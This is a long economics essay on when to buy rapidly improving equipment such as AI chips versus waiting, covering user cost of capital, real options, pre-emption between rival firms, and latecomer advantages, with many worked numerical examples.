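The price has to be for equipment of constant quality. The Cleveland Fed article compares a 1970 IBM mainframe, which cost $4.67 million, with a late-1990s personal computer costing less than $1,000. The price of the machine fell by a factor of more than 4,600, but the price of a given calculating speed fell by a factor of about 62,000. This quality-adjusted decline is roughly 40% a year, similar to the recent rate of improvement in AI chips. For American equipment as a whole, the quality-adjusted price fell by 3.2% a year after the Second World War.

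The next step is to turn g into a contribution to growth. Equipment receives about 17% of income in the model and buildings 13%. If g_z is the rate of disembodied progress, productivity grows in the long run at

(g_z + 0.17·g)/(1 − 0.17 − 0.13)

Dividing by 0.70 accounts for the additional equipment and buildings that higher output pays for, which raise output again. With a g of 3.2%, better equipment adds about 0.78 percentage points to annual productivity growth. *Trend breaks and the long-run implications of investment-specific technological progress* (Moura, 2021) gives the original result as 0.77 points out of total annual growth of 1.34% between 1954 and 1990, so by this method about 58% of American productivity growth came from better equipment.

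Later estimates vary widely:

| Source | Period | Yearly improvement in equipment | Share of growth from better equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwood and colleagues | 1954–1990 | 3.2% | 58% |
| Cleveland Fed | postwar | 3.2% | 37%, plus 15% from better buildings |
| Greenwood and Jovanovic | postwar | 4% | 63% |
| Moura | 1950–1977 | 0.4% | 4% |
| Moura | 1978–2019 | 3.2% | 76% |

Much of the disagreement is about price data. Moura used official prices, which according to the Cleveland Fed article adjust only partly for quality, and found a share of 32% for the whole period from 1950 to 2019. Karl Whelan had earlier found 25% using official data. The quality-adjusted series shows equipment getting cheaper fairly steadily since the 1940s, so Moura's 4% for the early decades is probably too low. The 76% for the later period is a share of a small total, since growth had slowed to about 1%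 a year.

Computers may also distort the average. Moura cites research attributing the rapid fall in equipment prices to computers, while the prices of other equipment were more stable. If so, a g of 3% or 4% would be too low for computers and too high for most other equipment.

Greenwood and colleagues criticised conventional growth accounting as conceptually flawed. Oulton (2004), in *Investment-specific technological change and growth accounting*, disputes how novel their method is, arguing that, as far as technology is concerned, their model is a special case of conventional growth accounting. Solow welcomed the revival of embodiment but was uneasy that the measurements now depended on assumptions about how firms set prices. He suggested trying other assumptions to see how much the results changed.

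The model also does not easily explain why productivity growth slowed sharply in the 1970s while equipment kept improving. Greenwood and Jovanovic suggest that firms needed years to adopt computers and learn to use them. In their simulation, when g for equipment rises from 3.5% to 5%, output per worker stays below its old path for about thirty years. If they are right, rapid improvement in new machines can make old ones nominally obsolete well before the new ones are productive enough to replace them.

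### Obsolescence and losses are different things

In these models, the buyer of a machine that becomes obsolete does not necessarily lose money. At a g of 20%, someone who paid $120,000 for the machine in the example would scrap it after 4.6 years but still make a profit, because its net rents were worth $146,000 on the day of purchase. A buyer who paid $500,000 when g was 5% would keep the machine for 18 years and lose $33,000. Whether competition keeps prices low enough to compensate buyers for the obsolescence they expect is a separate question.

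A mistaken forecast of g does far more damage. A buyer who expects 5% progress may reasonably pay $467,000. If progress turns out to be 20%, the net rents are worth only $146,000, and the buyer loses more than two-thirds of the money. A buyer who paid $120,000 earns more than the bank's 5%, but might have done better still by buying a newer machine a year later.

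## The case for investing now: machines earn, and prices allow for obsolescence

A firm that waits a year for a better machine goes without a machine in the meantime. The case for investing now is that a machine can earn enough in that year to make up for losing nearly half its value.

### What a day's delay saves and costs

Suppose a machine costs $100,000, the interest rate (r) is 5%, physical decay (d) is 5% and the rate of frontier improvement (g) is 60%, all annual and continuously compounded. A firm that delays the purchase by a day earns about $14 in interest and avoids about $14 of wear. The same capability also costs $164 less the next day. The delay saves $192 in total, which is 70% of the price at an annual rate.

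In return, the firm gives up a day's net rent. If the yield (y) is 80%, that is $219, and each day of waiting costs the firm $27. If the yield is 50%, the lost rent is only $137, and waiting gains it $55 a day. So waiting pays only if

y < r + d + g

Economists call the right-hand side, multiplied by the machine's price, the user cost of capital. Dale Jorgenson based a theory of investment on it in 1963. Jorgenson (1967), in *The Theory of Investment Behavior*, derives it from the value of a machine. At date t, a machine bought at date s still delivers a fraction e^(−d(t − s)) of its original services. If a year's services from one full machine are worth c(t), the machine's price q(s) should equal the discounted value of everything it will deliver:

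q(s) = ∫ c(t)·e^(−(r + d)(t − s)) dt, from t = s onwards

Differentiating this with respect to the purchase date s and rearranging gives

c = q·(r + d) − q̇

where q̇ is the rate at which the price of a machine of constant quality is changing. When that price falls at rate g, q̇ is −g·q, and c becomes q·(r + d + g). Jorgenson interprets c as the rent that a firm implicitly charges itself for using its own machines. Whelan, in *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity*, reaches the same expression for computers that improve and get cheaper at once.

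The rule needs only current figures: the rent, the price, the interest rate, the rate of wear and how fast the price is falling. The wait calculation needs a forecast for the whole wait, which for Barnard's Star meant several centuries. In Jorgenson's model, someone who wants to spend the income soon should buy the same machines as someone who wants to save it.

The threshold is a rate at one moment, so it can differ from the figure for a whole year. In the example of the two firms with $10 million, the price of capability halved in a year, which is a g of 69%. Interest raised the threshold to 74%, but the early buyer needed net rent of only 55% of the purchase price over the year. These figures are consistent because rent that starts at a yearly rate of 74% and falls along with the price of capability adds up to 55% by the end of the year, including interest. Geske, Ramey and Shapiro (2004)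 warn in *Why Do Computers Depreciate?* that the formula is a poor approximation for whole periods when prices fall as fast as those of computers.

### A buyer, a lender and a holder of cash

If the yield on new machines stays constant, the rent on a given amount of capability falls at rate g, as its price does. The wealth of an investor who puts all net rent into more machines then grows at y − d − g, which is 15% a year at a yield of 80% and −15% at a yield of 50%. The table compares such investors with one who lends at 5% and one who keeps idle cash. Each starts with $1 million.

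| Investor | Yearly growth of wealth | Wealth after 1 year | Wealth after 5 years | Capability it can buy after 5 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, y = 80% | 15% | $1.16 million | $2.12 million | 42.5 |
| Lender | 5% | $1.05 million | $1.28 million | 25.8 |
| Holder of cash | 0% | $1.00 million | $1.00 million | 20.1 |
| Buyer, y = 50% | −15% | $0.86 million | $0.47 million | 9.5 |

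The first buyer more than doubles their money, even though the original machines lose 96% of their value over the five years. The last buyer ends up with over nine times their starting capability, but someone who held cash could now buy more than twice that amount. With yields between 65% and 70%, a buyer makes money but would have made more by lending.

Reinvesting in machines makes the gain much larger, but buying can beat waiting even without it. If the first buyer bought machines only once and lent out the rents at 5%, the buyer would have $1.46 million after five years, still more than the lender.

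If y is zero, as in the wait calculation, the threshold rule also favors waiting at any positive g. The two arguments diverge once the equipment earns net rent that its owner can reinvest.

Leaving g out of the threshold is an expensive mistake. Jorgenson and Siebert (1968), in *Optimal Capital Accumulation and Corporate Investment Behavior*, used data from fifteen large American companies to compare two versions of the theory, one in which firms count the gains and losses from changing machine prices and one in which they ignore them as temporary. A firm of the second kind would set its threshold at r + d, or 10% in the example. It would therefore buy machines that yield 50%, and its wealth would shrink by 15% a year.

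### Machines that build machines

When a machine earns an unusually high yield, buyers bid up its price, which normally brings the yield down. But if machines produce more machines, a higher price also raises the value of what they make. Suppose one machine can build the equivalent of two more in a year, after running costs. Its yield is 200%, and it stays at 200% even if the price of machines doubles.

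It helps to measure such returns in machines instead of money. Keynes pointed out in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that every durable good has a rate of interest in terms of itself. In one example, 100 quarters of wheat cost £100 today and £107 for delivery in a year, while money earns 5%. Someone who sells the wheat and lends the money will have £105 in a year, which buys only 98 quarters, so the wheat-rate of interest is −2%. The machine's own rate is 200% minus 5% for wear, or 195%. To convert this into a return in money, an investor subtracts the rate at which machines are getting cheaper.

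Even at a g of 100%, when the price of a given capability falls by 63% in a year, the buyer's wealth grows at 95% a year. After one year, someone who held cash can buy 2.7 times as much capability as at the start, while someone who bought at once has seven times the starting amount. With interest at 5%, waiting pays only if g is above 190%, that is, if prices fall by more than 85% a year.

Old machines may also lose less value from progress when they build other machines. If an old robot can assemble robots of the latest design as quickly as it assembled earlier ones, the better design raises the value of the old robot's output. For the owner, that part of the progress is disembodied, since it benefits a machine already in use.

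An advantage this large would not last in a competitive market. Investors who bid up today's price of machines make the later fall steeper, which raises g, and those who borrow to buy machines push up the interest rate. Both effects raise the threshold towards the yield. If most of the adjustment comes through interest, lenders will do as well as buyers, but anyone who holds idle cash will do much worse.

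The example also assumes that machines do nearly all the work of building machines. If the factory needs scarce engineers, land or electricity, these can become more expensive as the business grows, and the higher running costs will absorb much of the 200%. Construction time also lowers the return, because the factory earns nothing until it is finished.

### How competition brings the yield to the threshold

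If everyone can see that machines yield 80% and the threshold is 70%, more investors will buy. Keynes gave two reasons why the yield then falls. More machines compete for the same customers, which lowers rents, and machine makers working near capacity charge more. The rise in machine prices usually matters more in the short run, and the fall in rents matters more in the long run. Investment continues until the yield, y, falls to 70%. The buyer's wealth then grows at 5% a year, the same rate as the lender's, so there is "nothing to choose" between buying and lending, as Keynes put it.

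The yield also returns to the threshold from below. Suppose it is only 50% and everyone decides to wait. The machines already in use wear out slowly, so rents hardly change at first, but the price of new capability keeps falling at 60% a year. After about seven months, the same rent is 70% of the lower price, and buying is as profitable as waiting. If g were 5%, the threshold would be 15%, and a yield short of it by the same proportion would take nearly seven years to recover. Fast progress therefore gives each investor a stronger reason to wait, but if everyone waits, buying becomes as profitable as waiting sooner.

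On this view, the price of a machine already allows for the obsolescence that buyers foresee. As Keynes noted, people who see better equipment coming expect a lower return on what they buy today. In the example, the net rents from a dollar's worth of new machines have a present value of

y/(r + d + g)

provided that the yield on new machines stays constant. At a yield of 70% the rents are worth exactly $1. A buyer knows that the machine will lose 48% of its value in the first year, and the rent is high enough to make up for it.

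Only surprises then make one investor richer than another. If g turns out to be 90% just after the purchase, the same initial rent makes a $1 machine worth only 70 cents, and investors who held cash come out ahead. If g turns out to be 30%, the rents appear to be worth $1.75. But anyone can still buy a new machine for $1, so unless machines are scarce, competition from new buyers will remove most of that gain. Bad news about obsolescence can therefore cost owners more than they gain from equally surprising good news.

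Evidence on computers fits the neutral view fairly well. Geske and colleagues collected 3,112 prices of used Compaq and Gateway computers from 1990 to 2001 and compared them with the prices of the same models when new. A computer's price fell to about a third within two years, and the average loss was 45% a year. With 5% interest, using a computer for a year cost about half its price. *Is Information Systems Spending Productive?*, which used data on 367 firms, estimated that computers earned a gross return of more than 50% a year. Much of that return would only have made up for the fall in the computers' value. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different computers and a gross return may leave out some running costs, which can be large. Whelan cites an estimate that firms spent $2.30 on technical staff and consultants for every dollar they spent on computer hardware in 1998.

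The used prices also show that a machine can lose value faster than g. Equivalent new computers fell in price by 32% a year on average, and used ones lost value faster. Part of the difference was the immediate loss on resale, but much of it came from software. Cheaper hardware encouraged programmers to write more demanding programs, which old computers ran badly. As Geske and colleagues point out, a program that needs a 400-megahertz processor will not run well on two 200-megahertz machines. Where several old machines can't do the work of one new one, a buyer should replace g in the threshold with the full rate at which old machines lose value to new ones.

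Returns are also equal only for the investor who is barely willing to buy. A firm that can earn 90% on machines that earn others 70% still gains by buying now, because its rivals' bids do not take away its advantage.

### Owners who cannot resell

The threshold rule compares buying now with buying a moment later, so it assumes the owner can undo the purchase. Biswas cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's result that looking one moment ahead gives the best investment plan if the investor has perfect foresight and can reverse the investment. If the owner cannot sell, the rule may fail even with perfect foresight.

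Suppose a firm's machines will yield 80% for one year and 40% from then on, because it will lose its best customer. Under the rule, the firm should buy, since 80% is above 70%. If it can sell the machines after a year at the price of equivalent new capability, its receipts are worth $1.07 today for every dollar spent. If it has to keep them, its receipts are worth only 86 cents. In that case, a firm that knows it will lose the customer should not buy the machines, even though they will be profitable throughout the first year.

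Most owners are somewhere in between. In Geske and colleagues' data, personal computers immediately lost about 21% of their value on resale, regardless of age, which may reflect the costs of installing and selling them. An earlier study found a loss of about 40% for forklifts from closed aerospace plants. A 21% loss would reduce the firm's $1.07 to 97 cents. If every firm in the industry has lost customers, there may be no buyers even at the reduced price.

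The rule still holds in many cases. Rogerson (2008), in *Intertemporal Cost Allocation and Investment Decisions*, shows that under a broad range of plausible conditions, a firm that cannot recover its investments can still choose the best plan by looking one period ahead, provided it spreads the cost of each machine over the years in a suitable way. This works because a growing firm does not need to sell machines. If it is going to buy more next year anyway, a machine bought today replaces one it would have bought then at next year's price.

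The decision depends on whether the firm will ever want to reduce its capability faster than its machines wear out (5% a year in the example). Steady progress makes that less likely, because firms usually use more capability when it gets cheaper. A slump in demand could make the firm want to cut back that quickly, so an investor who cannot tell whether one is coming has a further reason to wait.

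### When everyone makes the same mistake

Competition can equalise only the returns that investors expect. If all investors underestimate g, they will all pay too much, and no one will bid the price down.

Something like this may have happened to buyers of computers in the 1990s. At a National Academies workshop around 2000, Jorgenson explained that a dollar invested in information technology has to earn about 5 cents a year for the cost of capital, 30 cents for depreciation, and enough to cover the fall in prices, which was about 15% a year before 1995 and then suddenly doubled to about 30%. The total rose from 50 to 65 cents, which Jorgenson rounded up to "essentially a dollar". The depreciation figure probably counts some obsolescence already included in the fall in prices, since Geske and colleagues found that age alone reduced the value of personal computers by only about 3% a year,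 but this overlap doesn't affect the 15-cent rise.

On Jorgenson's figures, a firm that bought computers yielding 50% in 1995 would have expected its wealth to grow by 5% a year, the same as a lender's. After prices began to fall faster, its wealth would have shrunk by 10% a year. The immediate cause of the faster fall was that chipmakers had shortened their product cycle from three years to two, and economists identified the break only some years later. The US Congressional Budget Office found that it and other forecasters had underestimated economic growth in the late 1990s, largely because computers improved faster than expected. But they were forecasting the whole economy, and a company that bought computers every month may well have noticed the change earlier.

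A shared mistake can also favour early buyers. If everyone expects g to be 60%, investors will hold back until machines yield 70%. If g turns out to be 30%, buyers' wealth grows at 35% a year until others notice.

### Shortages and booms

Machines take time to build, even when investors forecast well. In a shortage, the yield can therefore stay above the threshold until manufacturers expand production, and early buyers earn far more than lenders. The chip racks of late 2025 seem to have been in this position. Their yield was around 100%, while the improvement rate since 2023 implies a threshold of roughly 50% if decay is 5%.

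When yields are high, firms order machines that arrive later. Jorgenson and Siebert model firms that order enough machines to reach their desired stock once everything on order has been delivered. If each firm does this without allowing for its rivals' orders, machines ordered when the yield was 80% may all start running when it is 50%.

Investors may also keep ordering machines after the yield has fallen. Keynes thought that during a boom both borrowers and lenders tend to judge risks "unusually and imprudently low". When g is 60%, a yield of 50% would recover within months if people stopped buying, so it can stay that low for years only if new buyers keep coming. Each buyer pays a dollar for rents worth 71 cents. After three years at that yield, an investor who lent at 5% has 1.8 times as much as one who put the same sum into machines.

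Debt speeds up the losses. Suppose a firm borrows at 5% to buy half its machines, reinvests all its net rent and adds the interest to the loan. At a yield of 80%, its wealth at first grows at 25% a year, compared with 15% without debt. At a yield of 50%, its wealth at first shrinks at 35% a year, and after about three and a half years the firm owes more than its machines are worth.

An investor who foresees the boom can profit by waiting, but waiting does little to stop the boom. Few markets let investors sell machines they don't own, so a skeptical investor can only lend the money or leave it in the bank, which may lend it to someone who is still buying machines.

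## Uncertainty and rivals: what keeping the choice open is worth

The threshold r + d + g leaves out the value of what an investor can learn by waiting. That value can be large when a purchase is hard to undo, but it is smaller if a rival may take the opportunity first.

### What a year's news is worth

Suppose a plant costs $1 million and has no resale value. It earns $50,000 in its first year, and at the end of that year its future earnings will be worth either $1.5 million or $700,000, with equal chances. At 5% interest, building now brings an expected gain of $95,000 in today's money. Waiting a year is worth more, $238,000 today, because the firm can then build only if the future earnings are worth $1.5 million. It gains $500,000 half the time and loses nothing otherwise.

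If the firm could sell the plant back for its full cost after a year, building now would also be worth $238,000. Waiting is therefore worth more because the firm cannot undo the purchase. Economists call the chance to invest later a real option because it resembles a stock option, which gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy a share.

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out how long a firm should hold out when news keeps coming. In their model, a project's value moves up and down at random, its cost is fixed, and the firm can invest once, at any date. The firm chooses a multiple C of the cost at which it will invest. A higher C means a larger gain, C − 1 for each dollar of cost, but the project will take longer to reach it and may never do so. For a project worth exactly its cost today, the expected discount for that delay is C^(−b). The firm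 therefore maximises (C − 1)·C^(−b), which gives

C = b/(b − 1)

The number b depends on the interest rate r, the volatility σ (the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in the project's value) and the payout rate δ (the income that a firm forgoes each year by not owning the project, as a share of its value):

b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √( ((r − δ)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ² )

The number b is also the percentage by which the option's value rises when the project's value rises by 1%. If interest and payout are both 5%, b equals 1/2 + √(1/4 + 0.1/σ²). At a volatility of 30%, b is 1.67, and the firm should wait until the project is worth 2.5 times its cost. At 60%, b is 1.23 and the multiple is about 5.4. A volatility of 22% gives a multiple of 2, and McDonald and Siegel put the volatility of the American stock market at about 20%.

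These multiples are hard to reach. In this example the project's value has no tendency to grow, so a project worth its cost today has only a 40% chance of ever being worth 2.5 times as much and, at the higher volatility, an 18% chance of ever being worth 5.4 times as much. A firm that follows the rule will never undertake many of the projects it considers. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* made this approach standard.

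### A smaller premium for fast-improving machines

The multiples of 2.5 and 5.4 assume that a year's wait forgoes only 5% of the project's value. Waiting to buy an AI chip forgoes far more. Suppose that the price of a given capability falls at rate g and that the rent on it falls equally fast on average, but with random ups and downs. McDonald and Siegel also solved the case in which the cost changes, and their solution then gives

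b = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2(r + g)/σ²)

Here σ is the volatility of the machine's value relative to its price. With g at 40%, interest at 5% and decay at 5%, the threshold yield without uncertainty is 50%. Multiplying this by b/(b − 1) gives the yield that justifies buying a machine with no resale value.

| Volatility | Multiple when interest and payout are 5% | Multiple when g is 40% | Yield needed when g is 40% |
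|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 20% | 1.9 | 1.2 | 62% |
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.4 | 69% |
| 60% | 5.4 | 1.9 | 93% |

Fast progress raises the yield that a buyer needs, but it lowers the multiple by which uncertainty increases that yield, because a buyer who waits for news gives up so much rent each year. The chip racks of late 2025 yielded around 100%, so they would have met the requirement even at 60% volatility, assuming their rents fell only as fast as chip prices. Rents can fall faster when a shortage ends, which is a reason for more caution, although the chance of reselling the chips partly offsets the risk of buying.

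### When the uncertainty is the next machine

Buyers of machinery often get their most important news all at once, when a better model appears. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that buyers pay close attention to the timing and size of future improvements, so expecting progress can lead them to put off buying machines that are already worth having. A government that speeds up innovation among machine makers may therefore slow the adoption of their machines.

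In *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology*, Balcer and Lippman (1984) modeled a firm that knows what today's technology is worth but not when a better version will arrive. In their model, news of a discovery can make the firm put off buying the current version.

Suppose that the next machine will make today's worthless, that the firm will buy the new one in any case, and that the new machine could arrive at any moment but is five years away on average. The yearly chance of arrival is 20%, so at 5% interest, today's machine must yield 25% to be worth buying. If an announcement cuts the expected wait to two years, the required yield rises to 55%, and a firm about to buy a machine that yields 40% should hold off. If the new machine then fails to appear and the expected wait returns to five years, the firm should buy the machine it turned down.

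Some evidence supports Rosenberg. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, studied makers of printed circuit boards deciding whether to adopt surface-mount technology, a new way of attaching components. Uncertainty about further progress discouraged them from adopting the version on sale. Firms with more skill and knowledge also tended to adopt later, which suggests they were not waiting out of ignorance.

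Steelmakers waited much longer. The basic oxygen furnace dates from 1949, but no major American steel producer used it until 1964, according to Hoppe's *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (2002). The furnace accounted for 12% of American capacity by 1968 and 80% by 1980. The economist Ulrich Doraszelski suggests that steelmakers were waiting for it to mature, but old furnaces that still covered their running costs would also have slowed the change.

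*Investment in technological innovations* (Grenadier and Weiss, 1997) models a firm that faces a sequence of innovations and learns from each one it adopts. The firm can follow one of four strategies. A compulsive adopter buys every innovation, and a leapfrogger skips one and buys the next. A buy-and-hold adopter buys early and keeps what it has. A laggard waits until the new generation arrives, then buys the old one at a lower price. The firm has a reason to buy a machine it expects to replace, because experience with it makes the next one more valuable.

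*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies similar reasoning to companies deciding when to install AI systems. Whether faster progress favours waiting depends on how much of it an installed system can absorb without another large outlay. Suppose a company that waits is 80% likely to install a system next year, while installing one now would raise its skill at using AI by a quarter. Faster progress then favours waiting if the installed system captures less than 64% of the improvement. A small pilot can be better than either installing now or waiting if the company learns enough from it to cover its cost.

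Tewari cites a finding that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after a popular AI assistant launched in late 2022. This is consistent with firms choosing to wait, but they might instead have cut investment because they feared for their business. The model also leaves out rivals, who can greatly reduce the value of waiting.

### How the fear of coming second shortens the wait

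Suppose a new market will earn a sole supplier $10 million a year, or two suppliers $4 million each. A plant costs $100 million today, its price falls at 20% a year, the interest rate is 5% and plants never wear out, so the threshold yield is 25%. A firm with no fear that a rival would build first would build when the price had fallen to $40 million, after 4.6 years. A later entrant, earning only $4 million a year, would build when the price reached $16 million, after 9.2 years. In today's money, the leader's position would be worth $51 million and the later entrant's $40 million.

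Both firms want to lead, so if one plans to build after 4.6 years, the other will plan to build slightly sooner. Each keeps choosing an earlier date than the other until leading is worth no more than following, which happens at 1.4 years from now. The leader then pays $75 million for a plant that yields 13%, about half the threshold. It owns a plant almost eight years before its rival does, but each firm's position is now worth the same $40 million.

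Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, proved that the threat of pre-emption equalises the two firms' returns in this way. In an earlier model by Jennifer Reinganum, the leader does better than the follower because both firms commit to their adoption dates at the start and cannot react to each other. Fudenberg and Tirole's result holds for two firms but not, in general, for more.

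Competition can reduce the gain even further. Riordan and Salant (1994) considered two firms that compete on price while technology keeps improving. One firm makes every adoption, yet the present value of its profits over the whole sequence is zero. This need not happen if the firms compete in other ways, for example by choosing how much to produce.

Steven Grenadier's 2002 model covers firms that keep adding capacity as demand fluctuates. *Preempting Preemptive Investment* (Novy-Marx, 2009) gives the prices at which such firms invest. If a 1% price cut raises sales by 2%, a monopolist adds capacity only when the product's price reaches twice the level at which fully competitive firms would. Two equal firms invest when the price is a third above the competitive level, and ten equal firms when it is about 5% above. As the number of firms grows, an investment's expected profit approaches zero,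 and so does the value of being able to delay.

Firms still delay investment when they face competition. In John Leahy's 1993 analysis of competitive industries, which Novy-Marx uses as a benchmark, new plants stop the price from rising after good news, but nobody removes plants after bad news. The owner of a new plant therefore has more to lose than to gain, so firms wait for a high price before they build. With 5% interest, 30% volatility in the price, no expected growth and plants that never wear out, a plant has to earn 12.5% of its cost in the year it opens to break even. That is 2.5 times the interest rate, the same multiple as for the lone firm. A high yield on new machines can therefore be compensation for risk rather than a sign that they are a bargain.

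The firms in Grenadier's model, like those in Reinganum's, follow plans that do not respond to what rivals build. Kerry Back and Dirk Paulsen objected that firms able to respond would pre-empt one another. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (2024) confirms that when firms can respond, simple rules such as "invest when the price reaches this level" preserve none of the option's value. More elaborate strategies can preserve some of it.

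Novy-Marx shows that a firm can keep rivals out permanently by building more than it needs only if demand never grows or fluctuates and capital never decays. Otherwise new openings keep appearing, and the smaller firm has reason to invest ahead of the larger one. Overbuilding should therefore be a poor defence for an owner of AI chips, which lose much of their value within a few years. Novy-Marx accepts that leaders can gain a lasting advantage in other ways, such as through a product that becomes more useful as more people use it.

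### When each firm waits for the other

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from being first is small enough, both firms may wait and adopt together late. This can happen when they already have profits to lose. Suppose each earns $10 million a year with an old technology. A firm that adopts a new one alone earns $18 million and leaves its rival with $6 million, but once both have it, each earns $11 million. The adoption cost and interest rate are the same as for the plant.

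If the firms race, one adopts within eight months and the other after eight years, and each is worth $176 million. If both wait 16 years, each is worth $207 million. A firm that adopted earlier, at the best moment for doing so, would be worth only $203 million because its rival would follow. Both the race and the long delay are equilibria, meaning neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone. Which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In the race, each firm is worth less than the $200 million it would be worth if the technology had never existed.

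Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, found a similar pair of outcomes for research projects with uncertain returns. Either a firm starts early for fear of its rival, or both firms start even later than a firm without competitors would.

Doubt about whether a technology works can also make firms wait for each other instead of racing to adopt it. In Hoppe's 2000 model, the first adoption shows everyone whether the technology works. If we apply the model to the new market with a $100 million plant, firms race to build when the chance of success is above about 70%. At 60%, building first is worth $22 million and following is worth $24 million, because the follower loses nothing if the technology fails. Each firm would rather follow, so neither builds for about seven years. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in 1987 that firms may also prefer a rival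 to go first when they can easily license or imitate its discovery.

### What decides between a race and a standoff

A race is more likely when the leader can expect a long period of high profits as the only supplier. In the new-market example, the threat of pre-emption brought the first plant forward by about three years. If two suppliers could earn $8 million each instead of $4 million, the second would enter sooner and reduce the leader's profits by less, and the first plant would come forward by only one year.

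Whether firms wait also depends on what makes the product better over time. Hoppe and Ulrich Lehmann-Grube compared products that improve as time passes with products that improve only while their developer spends money on research. Firms race to enter if improvement is free or cheap, but if it is expensive enough, they wait, and the later entrant does better. Kenneth Hendricks found that when firms are unsure whether their rival can innovate, they adopt later and keep some of the gain from being first.

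The evidence that firms pre-empt one another is thin. David Genesove studied American daily newspapers adopting offset presses between 1964 and 1967. Where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt, as one would expect if rivalry had been speeding up adoption. But a study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found that firm size and expectations mattered, with little sign that firms were competing to be among the first to adopt.

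Firms can benefit from letting others enter a new product market first. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied 50 markets, counting pioneers that had failed as well as those that survived. They found that almost half of pioneers failed and later entrants did better on average. However, a study of 112 French industrial products found that followers did better the sooner they entered, so coming second may be profitable only for firms that are nearly ready.

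A disaster caused by one AI developer could also ruin its competitors. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop advancing. If another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 3% and carried a 1% risk of disaster, the firm would continue even if its rival had stopped. If the month would instead raise profits by 1% and carried a 3% risk, the firm would prefer to stop, but only if its rival stopped too. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused.

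In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that can see at once when a rival stops will themselves stop before the danger gets much larger than the reward. If they find out too slowly, neither may ever stop, and disaster becomes certain. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues more pessimistically that the size of the danger deters neither side, because the disaster would hurt both no matter who caused it and second place is worth almost nothing. They disagree largely because Tan assumes that the other side will press on regardless, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm that stops can lead its rival to stop as well.

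## Who gains from progress: those who paid for it or those who come later

The case for waiting depends on anyone being able to buy the most advanced technology available later. Astronomers who put off buying a computer benefit from chip research that other customers pay for. But if the firms that pay for progress can keep it to themselves, an investor who waits may be unable to get the better machine because a rival owns it.

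William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators captured about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. This does not show whether earlier or later producers gain more, because later entrants also have to sell at the lower prices.

### What a later entrant does not have to pay for

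A firm that copies a product usually spends less than the firm that developed it. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, studied 48 new products and found that copying one cost about 65% as much as developing it, on average, and took about 70% as long.

Countries can also save money by industrialising late. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that latecomers such as Germany and Russia could industrialise quickly because they could import modern machinery without repeating the experiments behind it. But a latecomer gains little from free knowledge if it cannot raise the money for large modern plants. In Germany the big banks provided much of this money, and in Russia the state did.

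A later entrant also doesn't have to fit new equipment to old. Thorstein Veblen (1915), in *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution*, complained that British railway wagons were too small. Larger wagons would have needed different tracks, terminals and loading gear, all of which Britain had built around the small ones. A country that built its railways later could choose a better size from the start. Marvin Frankel (1955), in *Obsolescence and Technological Change in a Maturing Economy*, extended the argument to industry in general. The more closely the parts of a plant depend on each other, the less its owner gains from modernising one of them.

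Existing profits can also discourage a firm from innovating, as Kenneth Arrow showed in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Suppose a firm already in the market (the incumbent) earns $10 million a year, and a new process would earn $15 million a year for whoever introduced it. The incumbent gains only $5 million by switching, while a newcomer gains the full $15 million. If the process costs the equivalent of $8 million a year, only the newcomer will pay for it. This assumes that the incumbent would keep earning $10 million without the process. If a newcomer would otherwise introduce it and take the whole market, the incumbent also gains the full $15 million by introducing it first, and Arrow's effect disappears.

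Finally, a later entrant may be able to buy what a failed pioneer built. The satellite telephone company Iridium spent about $5 billion on its network and went bankrupt in 1999. Investors then bought the working satellites and the rest of the system for about $25 million. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1992 that such bargains are most likely when the firms that could best use the assets are also short of money. A later entrant with cash can then do much better than one that has to borrow.

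### Why old plant should not be a handicap, and when it is

Veblen's argument has an obvious weakness. If a newcomer can build a modern plant for $100 million, so can an incumbent, whose old plant can keep earning until the new one opens. If the old plant is worth nothing, the incumbent can scrap it and be in the same position as the newcomer. What the incumbent paid for the old plant is a sunk cost, which no decision can recover, so it should not affect whether to replace it.

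By this reasoning, an incumbent with old machines may be behind in technology without being worse off. It keeps the machines because they still cover their running costs, as in the vintage-capital models. Even the British wagons may have been a sensible choice. Va Nee Van Vleck argued in 1997 that small wagons suited British coal merchants, who bought in small lots, and that the wagons saved on expensive deliveries by road.

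However, the reply assumes that one owner decides everything and can pay for the new plant. British collieries owned many of the coal wagons, while railway companies owned the tracks, a division the economist Charles Kindleberger emphasised in the 1960s. Suppose larger wagons would cost the collieries $30 million, new sidings would cost the railway $30 million, and the railway would save $80 million. The change is worth making, but the collieries will refuse unless the railway shares the savings with them. A newcomer that owned both the wagons and the tracks would build the better system.

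Debt can also stop an incumbent from rebuilding. Suppose a firm owes $80 million and its old plant is worth only $40 million. A new plant would cost $50 million and be worth $70 million. If the owners put in the $50 million, the firm's assets would be worth $110 million, and lenders could claim $80 million of that. The owners would get back only $30 million, so they would refuse a project that a newcomer without debt would accept. Stewart Myers described this problem in 1977. It matters for machines that become obsolete quickly, because their value can fall faster than the firm repays the loan that bought them.

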